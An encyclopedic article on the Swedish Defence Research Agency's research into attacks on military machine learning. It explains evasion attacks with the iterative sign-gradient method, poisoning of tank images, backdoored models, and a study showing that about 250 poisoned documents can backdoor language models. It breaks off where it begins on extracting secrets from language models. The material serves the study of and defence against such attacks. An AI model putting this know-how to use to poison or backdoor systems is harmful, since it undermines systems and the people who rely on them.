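# Swedish Defence Research Agency research on attacks against military machine learning

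## FOI and the ways a machine learning system can be attacked

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government agency that studies, among other things, the weaknesses of machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. FOI's researchers have made an image classifier mistake a minivan for a dog, and have tampered with training pictures so that a system labelled some tanks as cars. They have also tested whether an outsider can extract secret information from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against those attacks.

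### The agency and its customers

Sweden formed FOI in 2001 by merging the National Defence Research Institute (FOA), founded in 1945, with the National Aeronautical Research Institute (FFA), founded in 1940. FOA's magazine reappeared as Framsyn (2001), and its editors attributed the new name to the merger. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)* describes the agency's remit as research, technical development and inquiries for the "total defence", the Swedish doctrine that joins military and civil preparation for war.

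FOI reports to the Ministry of Defence and had just under a thousand employees in 2019. The Armed Forces and other state bodies commission much of its work, including AI systems and studies of how such systems fail. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI AI can support military planning* describes one such system, a language model that FOI developed for the Armed Forces to help officers plan under time pressure. Researchers tested it in two studies with 71 participants.

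The earliest of the works on attacks is *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a 2018 paper for NATO's Science and Technology Organization by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and two other FOI researchers. An FOI project on AI for decision support, funded by the Swedish Armed Forces' research and development programme, supported the work. The researchers identified three problems as the most serious for military AI: systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, systems that an opponent can manipulate, and too little training data. This section covers manipulation, which a shortage of training data makes worse.

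### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks. Their basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that lets only positive values through. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and many layers in a row make the network deep. The weights, which may number in the millions, determine how the network turns the pixels of a picture into an output.

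The network outputs a score for every class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if a toy network with only the classes tank, car and dog gives a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the network's answer is "tank". The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so they are divided among the available classes even when the picture shows none of them.

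Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training begins with a collection of labelled pictures and a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

loss = −ln(p_correct)

If the network gave the right class 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 10 per cent, the loss is about 2.3. The training program then works out the gradient, which is a list of how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step the other way:

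new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Repeating these steps over many pictures reduces the loss. The developers then test the model on pictures they kept out of training and put it to use, normally with its weights fixed.

Training a network takes a lot of data, so a developer who has only a few hundred pictures will usually start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a very large collection. Svenmarck and colleagues describe two ways of adapting one. The developer can replace the last layer with one for the new classes and train only that layer, or can then adjust the weights of the whole network too, which typically needs more data. Either way, the new model keeps most of what the old one learned about edges, textures and shapes. The benefit shrinks as the new task becomes less like the original one, so a model trained on holiday photos is less useful for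 sonar images than for traffic camera images.

### Where an attacker can get in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker may want to make a system useless to its owners (a loss of availability), make it give answers of the attacker's choosing (a loss of integrity), or learn something the owners meant to keep private (a loss of privacy). FOI's experiments are easiest to follow when grouped by where the attacker gets in.

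In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model and leaves its weights unchanged. The altered input, called an adversarial example, stays close to the original, often so close that a person notices no difference, yet the model gets it wrong. To find a suitable alteration, an attacker can use the same kind of calculation that developers use in training, but change the pixels to increase the loss instead of changing the weights to reduce it.

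An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the system is being trained. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples. Some attackers can also change the labels. Others can alter only the images and must leave the labels correct, which Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning. The attacker may aim to ruin the model's performance overall or to make it fail on a few chosen targets. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so the attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and what the system is later shown.

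The supplier of a model can attack it even more directly, by tampering with the weights. Svenmarck and colleagues ask how a developer would know that the person who uploaded a free model had no bad intentions, and they cite an experiment by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. The three planted a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs, so that it no longer recognised a stop sign with a sticker on it. They then retrained the network on clean data to recognise Swedish signs. Its accuracy still fell sharply when a sticker was on the sign, which shows that retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor.

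Attackers can also target the confidentiality of what the model has learned. By querying a trained model, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), reconstruct parts of that data, or get a language model to repeat it outright (data extraction). An attacker may also copy the model itself. Even membership inference, the weakest of these attacks, could matter to an armed force, because showing that a certain photograph was in the training set also shows that somebody took it. Encryption during training does not remove the problem. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model can still leak its training data through its answers, even if its developers kept that data secret throughout training.

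### What the attacker knows

How hard an attack is depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, settings and training data, and in the strictest version its defences too. Vassilev and colleagues justify this generous assumption as a worst-case test, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against attackers who know less. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of an online service can.

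Keeping a network's weights secret makes an attack harder but does not rule one out. Svenmarck and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker sends the closed system a modest number of queries, trains a substitute network on the answers, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute. Adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the original as well.

Many realistic cases fall in between, and the NIST authors call these gray-box. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data much like the training data. FOI's poisoning of tank images seems to belong here. According to *Armeijan tekoälyjärjestelmiä voidaan hakkeroida*, an article on the Finnish electronics news site ETN, the researchers found that the poisoning worked because the saboteur knew roughly what kind of system was involved. The article does not explain how rough that knowledge could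 be.

### What is different about defence

The owners of the objects a military classifier looks for want it to fail, and they may have a state's budget to spend on defeating it. JAPCC's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, gives this as the main reason machine learning needs to become more robust, that is, better at working when someone disturbs its inputs or its training data. It is also hard to predict when an attack will succeed, or what the system will do when it does. Civilian systems have opponents too. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against spam filters as early as 2008, and fraudsters probe bank software every day, but most of a civilian image classifier's errors come from bad light and odd angles that nobody created on purpose.

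In 2018 Svenmarck and colleagues suggested that a carefully designed pattern on the ground might deceive a drone's object detection. Saab, which makes camouflage, has since suggested exploring "adversarial camouflage" in *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*. This is printed netting that could lead an AI-supported sensor to mistake a tank for a tree, even though a human would see no resemblance. The passage gives no test results.

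There are serious reasons to think the danger is smaller than the research literature implies. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from the US Defense Department's systems. They found many of these attacks infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need to know too much and would have to deliver the attack by impractical means. Opponents can also still hide things in old-fashioned ways. The finding concerns hidden objects, so it does not settle how practical poisoning or data extraction would be. Still, the study rightly emphasizes what the opponent can find out.

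This is where the shortage of military data does harm. Svenmarck and colleagues observe that armed forces collect plenty of recordings for debriefing, but not with machine learning in mind, and that large, good datasets are rare. Some existing data is too sensitive to share. Simulators can produce labelled artificial images, but a model trained on them may do poorly on real ones. Developers therefore turn to public data. In the talk *AI Security and Insecurity* (2019), Brynielsson of FOI argued that civilian research drives the field and that defence should keep up and apply its findings rather than develop everything from scratch. Brynielsson added that ten of the 8,500 participants at a leading machine learning conference in December 2018 had come from Sweden.

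Using public models and pictures is a sensible way for a country of ten million people to save resources, but an opponent can download them too. According to RAND, attacks are so difficult because they require knowledge of the target system, and building a defence system on a well-known public network gives an opponent part of that knowledge. The opponent may even have published some of the public material.

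### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

FOI has also studied a related subject, the use of AI to break into ordinary computer systems. *Artificially intelligent cyberattacks* (Zouave, Bruce and colleagues, 2020) reviews 96 publications and is part of a yearly series of literature reviews that the Armed Forces finance indirectly. It divides a cyberattack into five stages, from scouting the target to removing the traces, and identifies 19 uses for AI across them. The uses in the early stages were the most mature. One example is SNAP_R, a demonstration program from 2016 that picked out promising victims on Twitter and wrote each of them a tailored reply containing a link. More than 30 per cent clicked, compared with 5 to 14 per cent in earlier large-scale phishing campaigns.

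With SNAP_R, an attacker uses AI against a person, while in the minivan case the attacker targets the AI itself and needs only a few lines of code. The two kinds of attack overlap in one of the 19 uses, which Zouave and colleagues call classifier manipulation and place at the stage where the intruder gets in. Spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors are often classifiers, so fooling a model can be one step in an otherwise conventional break-in.

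The 2020 review is now out of date on attackers' use of AI. It cites an FOI survey from the year before, in which almost all the programs for automatic exploitation managed only simple attacks on weakened targets, although the surveyors expected rapid progress. The situation had changed considerably by November 2026. *AI-assisterade cyberangrepp och vikten av grundläggande cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026), a notice from Sweden's national incident-response team, CERT-SE, cites reports from several countries of attacks on energy, finance and health care with Artex, an open-source framework that connects AI models to penetration-testing tools. These attacks move so fast that CERT-SE tells organisations to be ready to make drastic decisions at short notice. Evidence about attacks that use AI does not directly show whether a military classifier can be fooled.

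### FOI's works by date

- **2018:** Svenmarck and colleagues, the NATO paper on military AI, with the minivan demonstration.
- **May 2019:** Brynielsson, a talk that shows the same demonstration in more detail.
- **March 2020:** Zouave and colleagues, the review of AI as a tool in cyberattacks.
- **Late 2022 or after:** a study by seven FOI researchers of three ways to sabotage machine learning systems, including the tests with tank images and language models. ETN gives neither its title nor its date, but the reference to ChatGPT rules out anything earlier.

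## An image classifier made to see a dog in a minivan

To demonstrate an evasion attack, FOI researchers slightly changed the pixels in a photograph of a minivan that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled it a Siberian husky. Svenmarck and colleagues printed both versions in their 2018 NATO paper, beside an image of the difference between them, amplified 20 times to make it visible. In the 2019 talk, Brynielsson identified the classifier as Inception-v3, a widely used network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a public picture collection. The alteration took 15 iterations. Brynielsson also showed an image of random noise that the network labelled a Siberian husky after another 15 iterations.

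The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. FOI presented one photograph and one noise image, and its paper gives no success rate, step size or limit on the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which FOI cites for its method, reports a larger test of the same kind of attack on the same type of network. An ordinary Inception-v3 network correctly labelled 78.3 per cent of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, but only 0.7 per cent after the attack changed each colour value by at most 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. FOI's success with the minivan photograph was therefore probably not due to a lucky choice of picture.

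### The basic iterative method

FOI used the basic iterative method. In its targeted form, it works like this:

1. Choose a target class, such as Siberian husky, and calculate the loss as if that were the right answer. The loss is high at first, because the network gives "husky" a low probability.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For every colour value of every pixel, this shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
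3. Move every value by the same small step, α, in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
4. Clip the result. If a value has moved further than a chosen limit, ε, from where it started, put it back at the limit. Keep all values within the range that a picture file allows.
5. Repeat with the new picture.

In symbols, where x(n) is the picture after n steps, J is the loss and ∇J is its gradient:

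x(n+1) = clip(x(n) − α · sign(∇J(x(n), target)))

An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, uses the true class instead of the target and a plus sign instead of the minus. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that on ImageNet this can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, and targets an unlikely class to get more interesting ones. FOI presumably chose a target too, since the minivan and the noise were both classified as the same breed.

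Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one level per step, so 15 steps could change a value by at most 15 levels, about 6 per cent of the full range. FOI may have used a different step size.

### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a model much simpler than a deep network. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction does the most harm, the score moves by

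shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. No single input changes by more than ε, but the total grows with n.

The following numbers are an illustration and not FOI's data. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each has 268,203 inputs. Suppose that a linear model with that many inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, chooses between "minivan" and "dog", and that its mean absolute weight is 0.005. The attacker changes every input by 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary picture file can record:

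shift = 1/255 × 0.005 × 268,203 ≈ 5.26

The score in this model is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a minivan to the probability of a dog. If the model initially assigns a 95 per cent probability to a minivan, the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The attack lowers them to about −2.31, which corresponds to 9 per cent minivan and 91 per cent dog.

Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example had a size of exactly 0.005, noise that raised or lowered each input by 1/255 at random would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.01.

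Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. They supported this with the fast gradient sign method, which makes the whole change in one step and worked on a wide variety of models. If they were right, larger pictures should be easier to attack, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that they are in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on three sets of images, each at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For one hardened network that sorted photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the pictures fell about thirtyfold from the smallest size to the largest. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the difference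 shrank as the pictures grew.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some have proved that such examples are unavoidable if each class of pictures spreads smoothly enough over the space of all possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy tiny regions of that space, so the proofs do not apply. A robust classifier may therefore be possible in principle, but nobody has shown how to build one.

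### Attacks without access to the weights

The minivan attack was white-box, because calculating the gradient requires the network's weights. Svenmarck and colleagues describe two ways to attack a network without its weights. One is to attack a substitute network, and the other is to use a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. The attacker tries many alterations, keeps those that come closest to causing an error, combines and varies them, and tries again. The inventors of this attack found that changing a single pixel was often enough, although Svenmarck and colleagues note that people can often see the change.

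Keeping the model secret made little difference in a test by Zhang and colleagues at RAND. They attacked a small classifier that was 73 per cent accurate on clean pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. One who gathered separate training data and guessed the network's design wrongly still cut it to 18 per cent. This result fits poorly with RAND's wider conclusion that attackers need to know too much. However, the researchers suggest that a good stand-in model may have been unusually easy to build because the pictures were very uniform.

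FOI's method alters the image in many steps, which may also make it less suited to attacking an unknown system. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that such alterations carry over to other networks somewhat less well than those made in one step.

### The defences and how they have held up

Svenmarck and colleagues list four defences against altered inputs. They conclude that none completely solves the problem, especially if the attacker knows both the model and the defence. Some of the four were weaker than this conclusion suggests.

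Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the first one's probabilities, which keeps it from fitting the training data too closely. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had broken this defence by 2017 with stronger attacks, a result the FOI paper does not mention.

Feature squeezing simplifies the picture, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, to try to remove the alteration. Warren He and colleagues defeated it in 2017 with attacks that accounted for the simplification. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of on-off switches, with more switched on for a brighter pixel, so that the attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2018, showing that several defences of the time only hid the gradient and that an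 attacker could use an approximation instead.

Adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly, has lasted better, but its early form would not have stopped FOI's attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on one-step examples, and its accuracy against one-step changes of up to 4 levels rose from 27.2 to 74 per cent. The network still had almost no protection against the targeted multi-step method. Training on multi-step examples did not help either, and they suspected that such training might require much larger networks.

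Later researchers did get multi-step adversarial training to work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four ImageNet classifiers hardened this way, the strongest of which was Swin-L. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows how much the defence has improved, but the comparison is approximate because the attacks differ between rows.

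| Network | Largest change, in levels | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v3, ImageNet | 4 | 78.3% | 5.5% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Inception-v3 hardened with one-step examples, ImageNet | 4 | 77.4% | 7.5% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Swin-L hardened with multi-step examples, ImageNet | 4 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
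| Most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |

This is progress, but even Swin-L misclassifies more than a third of pictures under attack. Hardening also reduces accuracy on clean pictures, by an average of 8.5 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison of hardened and ordinary ImageNet models of the same design.

Hardened networks do not classify pictures as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two of four hardened classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be about half, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the result shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the others. The researchers then tried 17 other hardened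 models that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tried two less demanding measures on their small classifier. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order weakened the attacks but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 per cent. They also split the training data among three models, so that the owner could switch to another if one leaked. Each model had less data to learn from and scored only 10 to 12 per cent under a black-box attack, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. Splitting the data would be a poor choice for armed forces that have little of it.

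### From a picture file to a camera

FOI edited the picture file itself. An opponent who can alter only the object or the ground around it has a harder job, because changes as faint as those in the minivan picture are easily lost when photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. With the targeted method and a limit of 16 levels, Inception-v3 got 1 per cent of the altered files right, but 60 per cent of the photographs of them. It got 71.1 per cent of the photographs of unaltered prints right, so most of the effect had gone. Cruder one-step changes survived much better, with accuracy at about 36 per cent both before and after printing.

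Attackers can design patterns that still fool a classifier when photographed. Brynielsson's slides cite work by Athalye and colleagues, who 3D-printed a turtle that a network labelled a rifle. Svenmarck and colleagues suggested a similar attack, in which a pattern on the ground could deceive a drone, but they reported no test of it.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test by fixing printed patterns to a Jeep, laying others on the ground along its route, and filming it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detection models, which locate objects in an image as well as label them. Patterns added digitally cut detection almost to zero. The printed patterns caused errors at 100 feet, where the models could detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patterns stopped working because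 the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

They add that even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would expose a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That figure assumes errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames look nearly the same. The problem of size is a better reason to doubt that anyone could hide a moving vehicle this way.

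RAND also studied radar and speech. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-image detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and identifying objects, from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector brought it back to 56. In speech, a tailored adversarial alteration cut a speaker-identification program's accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while plain static cut it to 56 and a lower sampling rate to 32. RAND argues, partly from such results, that ordinary tricks are often more practical. The speech comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the adversarial alteration was meant to fool transcription software, not speaker identification.

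Svenmarck and colleagues discuss classifiers that search sonar images for mines, but do not report an attack on one. They suggest studying how noise, blur and partly hidden objects affect these classifiers.

### When the attacker can reach the video feed

RAND's study leaves out attackers who break into a network and alter images on their way to the classifier, partly because such intruders could also launch more destructive attacks. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines this case. The researchers used public video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances of 1 to 4.5 kilometres. With full access to the YOLOv3 detector, they calculated a single faint pattern to lay over every frame, using the same kind of repeated sign-and-clip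 step as FOI's attack, with a limit of 8 levels.

They designed the pattern on two of the vehicles and tested it on the other seven. In daytime infrared video, it reduced the detector's average precision by a median of more than 95 per cent. With patterns made separately for the other cameras, the mean reduction was 87 per cent in infrared at night and 75 per cent in visible light. Changing the distance weakened the effect somewhat more than changing the vehicle. A pattern designed at 1,500 metres cut average precision at the other distances by a median of about 90 per cent in daytime infrared. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

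The RAND and TNO results are compatible. RAND's patterns also worked very well when added digitally, but failed when a camera had to capture them through the air. TNO's attacker avoids that step by tampering with the camera or its output, perhaps during maintenance or through a software update. FOI's minivan example belongs with the TNO case because it shows what someone can do by altering an image file, but not whether paint or netting would work.

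How much this matters depends on whether an opponent could get such access. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful white-box attack on a well-protected military system generally unlikely, but potentially severe. RAND's reason for setting the case aside is not fully convincing, because an intruder may prefer a detector that seems to work but misses tanks to one that is obviously broken. Defenders might still notice the attack, since a detector that suddenly finds no vehicles may arouse suspicion and the pattern can make compressed video files larger. The TNO researchers do not know how well the attack would work on newer detectors.

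RAND's other recommendation is sensor fusion, which combines the results of several kinds of sensor. It helps against printed patterns because a patch on a roof would not fool a radar. TNO's results support the idea. The pattern for daytime infrared reduced average precision by only 29 per cent on visible-light video, and the visible-light pattern reduced it by only 7 per cent on daytime infrared. But an intruder who could reach both feeds could add a suitable pattern to each.

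Fusion also has to do more than take a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, even though it had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movements, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a fusion system keep tracking each object even when the sensors disagree about what it is.

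## Poisoned tank images and secrets in language models

Seven researchers from FOI's division for cyber defence and command technology later studied three ways to sabotage machine learning systems. One of the researchers, Björn Pelzer, told ETN that they had poisoned training images so that some tanks were wrongly classified as cars. This attack begins during training, unlike the minivan attack, which began after the classifier had been trained. The team also tested whether it could extract secret information from large language models such as ChatGPT. ETN does not identify the third method.

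ETN gives no figures either, such as the share of poisoned images or the number of tanks identified as cars. It also doesn't name the image model or the picture collection. FOI's test therefore shows that the poisoning can work, but not how much effort it takes.

### How poisoned pictures move a boundary

An invented example with one number per picture shows the mechanism. Suppose a program gives every vehicle a score for how much it looks like a tank. The training set holds 100 tanks with an average score of 8 and 100 cars with an average of 2. A very simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages and calls everything above it a tank:

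boundary = (8 + 2) / 2 = 5

A saboteur adds 20 pictures that score 9 and labels them "car". The average for cars goes up, and the boundary follows:

new car average = (100 × 2 + 20 × 9) / 120 ≈ 3.17

new boundary = (8 + 3.17) / 2 ≈ 5.58

A tank that scores 5.4, perhaps because a barn hides half of it, is now classified as a car. A typical tank is still classified correctly, since it would take 600 such pictures to raise the boundary to 8. Poisoning this crude mostly causes errors in borderline cases. A deep network has millions of weights instead of one boundary, so a more careful saboteur can train it to misclassify one kind of tank and still recognize the rest.

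The saboteur in the example has to know roughly how the classifier learns, as in FOI's test. If the developer had used medians instead of averages, and the correctly labelled cars all scored close to 2, the 20 false cars would have left the boundary at about 5. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training picture would mislabel tanks that score about 9 as cars, but the false cars would not change how it labels the half-hidden tank at 5.4.

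### Why public pictures make tampering feasible

ETN mentions the large collections of training pictures that anyone can download. These help a saboteur guess what data a developer is using, but to tamper with the data, the saboteur has to publish pictures where people compiling a collection will find them, or offer a doctored copy of the collection.

Some collections are easier to alter because they contain web addresses instead of pictures. One is LAION, which developers have used to train many image models. Anyone who buys an expired address on the list can put a different picture there, and later users of the list will download it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that someone could have replaced about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01 per cent of a LAION collection of 400 million, by spending 60 dollars on expired addresses. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists LAION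 and Wikipedia as widely copied sources from which small changes could end up in large training sets.

Tank pictures are much scarcer than pictures in general. For *AutoDetect*, a poisoning study at TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) searched public online sources for images of military vehicles and ended up with 1,456. Fifty convincing fakes would make up more than 3 per cent of a collection that size, but only a tiny share of a collection of 400 million.

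Armed forces can also make their own pictures with simulators. Svenmarck and colleagues propose making these pictures look more real with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. But the second network needs real pictures for comparison, and those may come from the same public sources.

### Backdoors in ready-made models

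Instead of poisoning someone else's training images, a saboteur can publish a trained model that is already compromised. In an experiment cited by Svenmarck and colleagues, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network for recognising American traffic signs on images of stop signs that had a sticker on them and were labelled as a different sign. Parts of the network learned to respond to the sticker.

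The backdoor survived retraining for Swedish signs because the new training pictures had no stickers, so retraining did not correct the parts of the network that responded to them. When a sticker appeared, those parts sent the retrained final layers a signal that had been absent from their training, and accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent.

The attackers lost some control when the attack passed from the American network to the Swedish one. In the American network the sticker produced a wrong answer they had chosen, while in the Swedish one it only made the answers less reliable. That would still be useful to someone who wants a sensor to fail at a particular moment. The developer would have trouble finding the fault beforehand because ordinary test pictures do not contain the trigger.

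### A poisoning test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10. They used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured patch into some of the training pictures, at 80 per cent patch to 20 per cent original, and relabelled the vehicles in them as military trucks. If the backdoor worked, the detector would classify any vehicle as a military truck when the patch was in view.

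The researchers chose a patch because an opponent could fix a printed one to a tank, while they thought it unlikely that an opponent could add faint noise to images inside a well-protected military system. The table gives the best result from nine patch sizes for each detector and share of poisoned images. The F1 score combines the share of vehicles in each class that a detector finds with the share of its labels that are right.

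| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | Highest attack success | Patch width, in pixels | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 15 | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 50 | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 30 | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 10 | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 35 | 69.1% |

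These are poor results for an attacker. The method had done better on everyday pictures, where its inventors poisoned 30 per cent of the training set and succeeded 48.5 per cent of the time on one public collection and 75.7 per cent on another. On the military pictures, it came near those rates only when it also damaged the detector so badly that any test on correctly labelled pictures would have exposed the attack. Patch size made no consistent difference, so an attacker would have to find a good setting by trial and error, and probably could not do that on an opponent's system.

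It is doubtful that the detectors learned the backdoor. In many cases, they classified vehicles without a patch as trucks at least as often as vehicles with one. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and that the patch caused few. If they are right, the backdoor failed, but the mislabelling alone worked fairly well as an attack, like the 20 false cars in the invented example.

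The researchers also added the patches digitally for both training and testing. A printed patch on a real tank might be less effective. RAND's printed patterns failed once the drone was too high for its camera to resolve them, whereas the TNO pictures mostly show large vehicles seen from the ground.

### Finding the poison before training

The same team built a program, AutoDetect, to find patched pictures before a developer trains on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained theirs on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patches badly. The program averages the rebuilding error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the picture if the highest average is unusually large compared with those from clean pictures.

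AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a random patched picture as more suspicious than a random clean one about 94 per cent of the time. It needs some pictures that the developer knows are clean, but 99 were enough for the military set, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

The program does not reliably detect small patches. On a large public collection, it scored 0.503 against patches 10 pixels wide, which is no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches that small could do much harm, but the most successful attack on YOLOv10 with 30 per cent of the pictures poisoned used patches of that size. If the wrong labels caused the damage in that attack, searching for patches would not reveal the cause. The researchers do not expect the program to do well against poisoning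 without a patch, and ETN does not mention a patch in FOI's test.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a targeted attack on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The attack worked with 0.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, which would be 50 recordings in a set of 10,000. It did so in three training runs with different random starting points.

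The two studies differ too much to compare directly. One used sound and the other pictures, and a detector has to find objects as well as label them. Liezenga and colleagues note that the stealthiest known attacks on image classifiers need much less poison than theirs did, and they warn of major risks if someone adapts those attacks to detectors. Since ETN describes FOI's target as an image classifier, the TNO results may make FOI's attack look harder than it was.

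Targeted poisoning is also hard to notice. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 vehicles, and ten of them are a particular model of tank. If the poison makes the classifier miss all ten and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by one percentage point, perhaps from 95 to 94. Few developers would investigate a loss that small, but they would see the failure at once if they checked the results for each type of vehicle.

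With very large training sets, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

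By contrast, more clean data would weaken the attack on the invented tank classifier. With 1,000 clean car pictures instead of 100, the saboteur's 20 pictures would move the boundary only to about 5.07, because each clean picture pulls the average back. A backdoor depends on a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data, so more clean data does little to correct it.

The language-model result may not apply directly to vehicle images, but it means users can't safely assume that a large dataset protects them just because most of the data is unpoisoned.

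### Secrets in language models

FOI's second reported test concerned extracting secrets from language models. ETN does not say whether the researchers succeeded, what kind of secrets they looked for or which models they tried. But the general cause of the risk is well understood and lies in how developers train these models.

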